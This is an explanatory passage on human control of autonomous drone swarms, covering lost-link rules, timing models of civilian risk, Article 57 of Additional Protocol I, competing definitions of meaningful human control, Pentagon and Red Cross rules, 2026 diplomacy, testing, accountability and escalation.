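Drones are safer if they break off an attack when they lose their communications link, but a defender can then stop the attack by jamming the link. Armed forces therefore have a strong reason to let drones continue without it. Shield AI says its software already pilots one-way attack drones in Ukraine without satellite navigation or communications. With such drones, a human makes the last decision before the link is lost, possibly before launch.

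Commanders could instead require permission that expires. The operator's station would send a renewal every second, and a drone that received none for a set time would break off its attack. Suppose each renewal has a 40 per cent chance of getting lost. If permission expires after 5 seconds, more than a third of the drones will abort by accident during an 80-second attack. With 10 seconds, only about one in 220 will, but a drone that has lost contact could fly another 250 metres before breaking off. Because losing contact ends the attack, this method works best where a failed attack does little harm.

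In a swarm, the designer must also decide what counts as a lost link. A drone that cannot receive the operator's signal may still be in contact with a neighbour that can. If every drone responds only to its own connection, some may return home while others continue, splitting the swarm. The drones could instead relay the operator's latest message with the time it was sent, so that they all have the same instructions and do not treat an old permission as a new one. A short wait before responding to a lost link would also help, since the mesh and the 5G network in the flights near Munich took a few seconds to reconnect.

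A sensible rule might let a drone that loses contact continue its search but attack only if the operator had approved the target within the last few seconds. Without that approval, it could move to an agreed place where the link is likely to work. This would give the enemy less reason to jam the link than an automatic return would, although jamming could still prevent new attacks.

### How long an early decision stays valid

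Prepared tactics, limits and target approval all replace control during the attack with control before it. They work while the situation stays as the commander foresaw it. A simple model shows how much the timing matters. If people arrive near a target at random, on average once every *τ* minutes, the chance that somebody has arrived *t* minutes after the last human decision is

1 − exp(−*t*/*τ*).

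The table compares a street where somebody arrives every half-hour with a patch of open sea where a civilian boat arrives once a day. The drones fly at 25 metres per second.

| Last human decision | Time until impact | Street | Open sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits set before launch | 20 min | 49% | 1.4% |
| Approval 2 km from the target | 80 s | 4.3% | 0.09% |
| Approval 200 m from the target | 8 s | 0.4% | 0.01% |

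In the street, approval at 200 metres is about a hundred times safer than limits alone if the operator looks carefully and rejects the target when someone is there. At sea, limits alone may be acceptable for a target that is easy to recognise. Software that reliably detects people could reduce the risk in either place, but the white pickups are a reason to be cautious about relying on it.

The model's results are too optimistic when the attack itself draws people in. Neighbours or medics may run towards the first explosion while later drones still follow a decision made when the street was empty. The model also assumes that the original information was right. Fink and Westlake warn that once communications start to fail, there may be little chance to correct bad intelligence, and late approval helps only if the picture reveals the mistake.

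Commanders can use the same calculation to set time limits. If they accept at most a 5 per cent chance that somebody has arrived, permission to attack should expire after about a minute and a half in the street but could last more than an hour at sea.

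## What law and policy require of human control over swarms

No treaty in force sets a time limit on permission to attack, and none deals specifically with swarms. The laws of war apply to attacks with any weapon. Some of the duties they impose apply before launch, and others continue until impact. A commander with a slow link to the swarm can still check a target before launch, but may be unable to call off the attack later.

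### Duties before the attack

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The rule of distinction allows armed forces to attack fighters and military objects but not civilians or civilian property. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The United States has not ratified the Protocol but accepts both principles as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

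Article 57 sets out how people who plan or decide on an attack must apply these principles. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and tactics that keep harm to civilians low, and refrain from an attack they expect to be disproportionate. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. None of these steps requires a radio link to the weapon. Gunners, for example, can complete them all before firing a shell that they cannot recall.

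The same steps are harder with a swarm that chooses its own targets. A gunner decides where the shell should land, but a commander who gives a swarm only an area and a type of target has to judge in advance how well the software will choose targets.

It is also unclear what counts as one attack. Suppose 20 drones search a town for rocket launchers and destroy six of them over 40 minutes. If the whole mission is one attack, one proportionality judgement at launch could cover all six strikes. If each strike is an attack, someone has to make six judgements, the last 40 minutes after launch. The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, which could describe either the mission or each strike. However, Article 51 forbids bombardment that treats several clearly separate military targets in a town as a single target. The comparison is imperfect because the drones do not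 bomb the houses between the launchers, but the rule is a reason against approving all six strikes with one general judgement.

### When civilians appear after launch

Under Article 57, an attacker must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. This duty lasts as long as the attack, so delay can make it harder to fulfil.

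In an invented example, eight drones attack a parked ammunition truck and are due to hit it one after another, five seconds apart. Twelve seconds before the first impact, a bus full of passengers stops beside the truck. The picture takes 1 second to reach the operator, who needs 15 seconds to decide. The order takes another second to reach the drones, and each needs 2 seconds to turn away. The whole response therefore takes 19 seconds. The first two drones hit 12 and 17 seconds after the bus stops, but the other six can still turn away.

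The operator has to stop those six, even though it is too late to stop the first two. If the first drone has already destroyed the truck, more strikes would bring no military advantage to justify them. An attack by several drones in sequence can therefore give the operator more opportunity to meet this duty than one large missile would. If all eight were due to hit together, the operator could not stop any of them.

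The operator's decision is difficult because the law does not require an attacker to stop whenever a civilian appears. Harm to a busload of passengers next to exploding ammunition would almost certainly be excessive, but harm to a single passer-by might not be. Software that turned the drones away whenever it detected a person would act faster than the operator and be more cautious than the law requires. It would also give an enemy a reason to keep civilians near its vehicles, even though the Protocol forbids doing so.

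The law can hardly require an operator to do the impossible and stop the first two drones. A 2005 study of customary law by the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, describes the duty as doing "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend the attack. But the planners still had a duty to choose suitable tactics. If a bus stops there every ten minutes, the chance that one arrives in the last 19 seconds is about 3 per cent. The planners could have found this out from a timetable and had the drones circle nearby until a bus had just left. Planners need to take more care before launch when an operator can do less after it. This reading of Article 57 is not settled law, but without it an attacker could escape the duty to cancel by choosing a weapon that nobody can stop.

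It is also unclear to whom the danger must become apparent. Suppose the lead drone's camera films the bus a minute before impact, but jamming keeps the picture from the operator. On a narrow reading, the danger has not become apparent, because no person has seen it. An attacker would then have fewer duties if its radios were worse. It seems better to treat the arrangements for getting such pictures to a person as part of the "constant care" that Article 57 requires. If the link is likely to fail, constant care could mean programming the drones to break off the attack when they detect a crowd and receive no reply.

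### What would make human control meaningful

Many governments and campaigners want a rule that deals with such weapons more directly, and they often call it meaningful human control. Verbruggen notes that the phrase has broad appeal, but that even its supporters disagree about what it means and how to use it. One version would require states to keep a significant human role in selecting and engaging targets.

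Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British organisation that did much to popularise the term "meaningful human control", set out a fuller account of it in 2016. He asked for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, and someone who is accountable. He also asked for timely human judgement and the potential for timely intervention. A swarm that nobody can reach after launch would fail the requirement for timely intervention.

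The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a different definition in 2018, with two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons for and against an action, and the outcome must be traceable to at least one person who understood the system and their own responsibility for it. Neither condition requires a person to intervene during the attack. A swarm without a radio link could in principle meet both if it reliably broke off the attack whenever its commander would have wanted it to.

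The same swarm would therefore meet one definition and fail the other. The second handles delay better, but it requires software that can recognise the commander's reasons in situations nobody foresaw. Verbruggen reported in 2019 that machines could not understand what words mean to people, and that experts disagreed about whether they would grasp an operator's intent in the foreseeable future. Language models have since become far better at interpreting instructions, but some drones in the Pentagon's June 2026 trials proposed parked civilian pickups as targets, so it would be rash to assume that software now meets this requirement.

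The United States has long opposed the term "meaningful human control". In a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks, it argued that the aim should be for machines to carry out the intentions of commanders and operators, and that more manual control does not always serve this aim. A homing missile, for example, may hit the intended vehicle more often than a bomb that a tired pilot aims by eye. This is a good objection to measuring control by how much a person does by hand, but it is weaker against Moyes's definition, which does not require manual steering.

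A rule written for single weapons may also be unsuitable for swarms. *Robotic Swarms*, a brief from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), argues that direct control of each robot would be counterproductive and most likely impossible, so human involvement has to focus on the swarm as a whole. This does not rule out having a person approve each target. In the Maryland demonstration, one approval covered five drones.

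### The Red Cross and Pentagon rules compared

The Red Cross set out its proposals for a treaty in 2021. The Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012 and requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

| | Red Cross proposals | Directive 3000.09, as revised in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | Ban weapons with unpredictable effects and those designed to attack people; limit target types, area, duration and number of strikes | Realistic testing; senior officials review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use |
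| During the attack | Effective human supervision | No general requirement for a person to watch or approve |
| Stopping the attack | A person must be able to intervene and switch the weapon off in time | A weapon that cannot finish within its set time and area must stop or ask the operator |
| Force | None unless states adopt them | Binding within the Pentagon, which can change the directive and waive the senior review |

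The directive and the Red Cross proposals overlap more than their supporters' public argument might suggest, since both rely on limits of time and area. They differ most when something unexpected happens inside those limits. If a bus stops beside the targeted truck within the permitted area and time, the directive's rule about exceeding the limits does not apply. The commander must still obey the laws of war, but the directive does not require a link fast enough for the operator to intervene. The Red Cross proposals would require that a person be able to stop the attack.

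"In time" still needs a definition. A fixed number of seconds in a treaty would not suit every case, because a stop order that takes ten seconds may be fast enough for a slow drone circling over the sea but far too slow for one diving into a street. A more useful rule would require that the attacker still be able to stop the drones after the last moment when civilians are likely to appear. Planners would then need to know the loop delay for a stop order and estimate how often people pass the target.

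The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons could affect swarms even more. It might cover a swarm with emergent coordination, which is hard to predict, even if the swarm's radio works well, but it probably would not cover a swarm that flies to fixed coordinates.

The Pentagon's directive does not require the senior review for supervised weapons that protect crewed bases or ships from "time-critical or saturation attacks", as long as the weapons select objects and not people as targets.

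The Pentagon's last confirmed revision of the directive, in January 2023, extended the exemption to supervised weapons defending uncrewed vehicles, which could include drones that protect other drones. Some critics think the definitions are now out of date. Tan (July 2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, still saw a need to update them and complained that no one could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has changed any other part of the directive since 2023.

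### What governments had agreed by the end of 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. At their review conference in November 2026, they gave a group of experts 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). They postponed deciding whether it would be legally binding.

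*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the long argument that led to this wording, and how a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 became weaker during the last days. At about two in the morning on the final Saturday, the text was still a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold, who supports a treaty, calls the result a process that gives Russia and the United States a veto over binding rules. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference defended the result as a "significant step forward".

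The disagreement is partly about whether existing law is enough. JURIST reports that Russia considered it adequate and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Most participating governments replied that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. The Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call for meaningful human control. The mandate does not specify whether a person would have to be able to stop an attack or only to authorise it.

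The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so no single country can block a resolution there. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later by 166 votes to 3. The second led to consultations in New York in 2025, open to all members. The United States supported the first resolution but joined Russia in voting against a new one in late 2025. These resolutions are not binding, but they may help build support for a treaty outside the Convention. Governments used such treaties to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, without the United States, Russia or China. A treaty on swarms without those three would leave out some of the countries most likely to use swarms.

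In November 2026, after US President Trump and Chinese President Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He also described a narrower agreement, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

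Bessent gave his account orally, and Voice of America reported that the military agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. China's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi urged the two countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

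The two countries were more precise about nuclear weapons in November 2024. The White House said that Xi and President Biden had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use them, and an official Chinese summary made the same point, according to a Reuters report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

Bessent's narrower formula would require little of a swarm operator even if it were put in writing. A commander who presses a start button is involved in launching an operation, so the formula would permit a swarm that chose all its targets afterwards and had no working link. It might not cover small operations at all. The United States and China also declined to join a declaration at an international summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, although China used the summit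 to promote what it calls "human-centered" military AI.

### Why testing each robot is not enough

Using a swarm can be unlawful if nobody knows what it will do. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that are studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Verbruggen wants this review to happen early, because defence projects involve so much money and prestige that their managers are unlikely to change course at the end.

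Reviewers cannot rely only on tests of individual drones, because a group can fail even if every drone works as designed. Suppose a drone may attack only after two reports of the same target. One drone mistakes a tractor for a rocket launcher and broadcasts a report. A second drone, which has not seen the tractor, relays the report. A third receives both messages, counts them as two separate reports and attacks. Engineers could fix this fault by labelling each report with the drone that made the observation, but they would find it only by testing several drones together or by analysing how they share information.

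Similar drones can also make the same mistake. If each one mislabels a certain kind of tractor 5 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, three drones will all be wrong about once in 8,000 cases. But if they use the same software and look from the same angle, all three may be wrong nearly once in 20 cases, and requiring them to agree would then add almost no safety.

Testing the whole swarm takes a great deal of work. If a swarm completes *n* independent trials without a dangerous failure, statisticians can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 flawless trials, or 120,000 individual flights for a swarm of 40 drones. The result holds only for conditions like those in the trials. An enemy could shoot down 9,880 combinations of three drones from the 40, and each combination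 might leave a different communication network.

Simulation makes it practical to run so many trials, but it can leave out important faults, such as unreliable communications. Users can also easily change a swarm's size to suit the mission, so a review of 20 drones may not be valid for 100.

Some guarantees about a single drone also hold for the swarm. If no drone can release a weapon without the operator's valid approval, the swarm cannot either, however unpredictably it moves. The same is true of a device that disarms each drone after ten minutes. Legal reviewers could therefore ask developers to build the most important limits into each drone, rather than make them depend on agreement within the group. These limits would not show that the swarm presents the right target for approval, and they can fail if all the drones share a software fault.

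### Blaming the operator or the commander

When an attack goes wrong, investigators may look first at the person who was supposed to supervise it. It would be unfair to blame an operator who had eight seconds to stop the drones but needed fifteen to understand the situation. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the system and its designers.

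Criminal law offers operators some protection, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and an operator who had no chance to prevent a strike did not intend it. But the armed forces could still discipline the operator, who might also feel guilty. Formally approving an attack does not make an operator fully responsible for it. Verbruggen warns that people's legal and moral responsibility can erode when they are only nominally engaged in an operation or accept a machine's recommendation uncritically.

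Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that responsibility rests with the commander who chose the weapon and set its limits. This is a strong reply, since commanders already answer for artillery shells and mines that they cannot call back. The same delay that excuses the operator can count against the commander. If somebody arrives in a street every half-hour on average, and a commander gives a swarm 20 minutes to attack there without further approval, the commander has accepted about an even chance that somebody will arrive in that time and cannot claim that it was unforeseeable.

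The reply is weaker if the commander had wrong or missing information. Suppose the developers reported a low error rate from tests in open desert, the legal reviewers accepted it, and the commander used the swarm within its approved limits in a farming area. If the swarm then attacks tractors, all of them contributed to the mistake, but perhaps none acted with the intent that a war crime requires. The law of command responsibility does not easily cover this case, because it concerns commanders who fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates, and a drone is not a subordinate that can commit a crime.

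The state remains responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no individual is guilty, and this can lead to compensation. In 1996 the United States, without admitting legal liability, agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Payment helps families but does little to deter the next commander. Armed forces could make individuals more accountable by having a named officer sign off on the swarm's tested error rate, its stopping time and the places where it may operate. If those details later proved wrong, investigators could see who had supplied them and who had ignored them.

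### When an opponent misreads a swarm

Delay can also cause harm before anyone has decided to attack. Verbruggen points out that even an unarmed surveillance swarm can escalate a conflict if the other side misunderstands its purpose. An opponent who sees 40 drones gathering near a border may be unable to tell whether they carry cameras or explosives. Some swarms may be deliberately hard to identify. UNIDIR's brief lists decoys among their possible uses, including swarms that imitate a much larger vehicle.

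Suppose a surveillance swarm turns towards a foreign base by mistake at 25 metres per second. The defenders first see it 5 kilometres away and believe they must open fire before it comes within 2 kilometres, so they have two minutes to decide. The swarm's owner needs 47 seconds to see the problem, decide and redirect the whole group. If the owner takes a minute and a half to notice the mistake, the swarm will still be approaching when the defenders must decide whether to fire.

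The defenders might jam the drones as a cautious first step. If the drones are programmed to continue when they lose their link, they will keep coming, and the defenders may take this as proof of an attack. If the defence is also automated, shooting could start before either government understands what has happened.

China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Such a channel could help them explain an incident before either side retaliates. It is unlikely to help during the two minutes, because an official would first have to learn of the mistake and then reach someone who could stop the other side from firing.

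Rules agreed in advance would not need a call. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea, under which their ships and aircraft were to avoid dangerous manoeuvres and simulated attacks. A similar agreement for swarms could set a minimum distance from foreign ships and bases. A useful distance would allow for the time it takes both to notice a mistake and to turn. In this example, the swarm flies almost 3.5 kilometres from its wrong turn until it completes its response.
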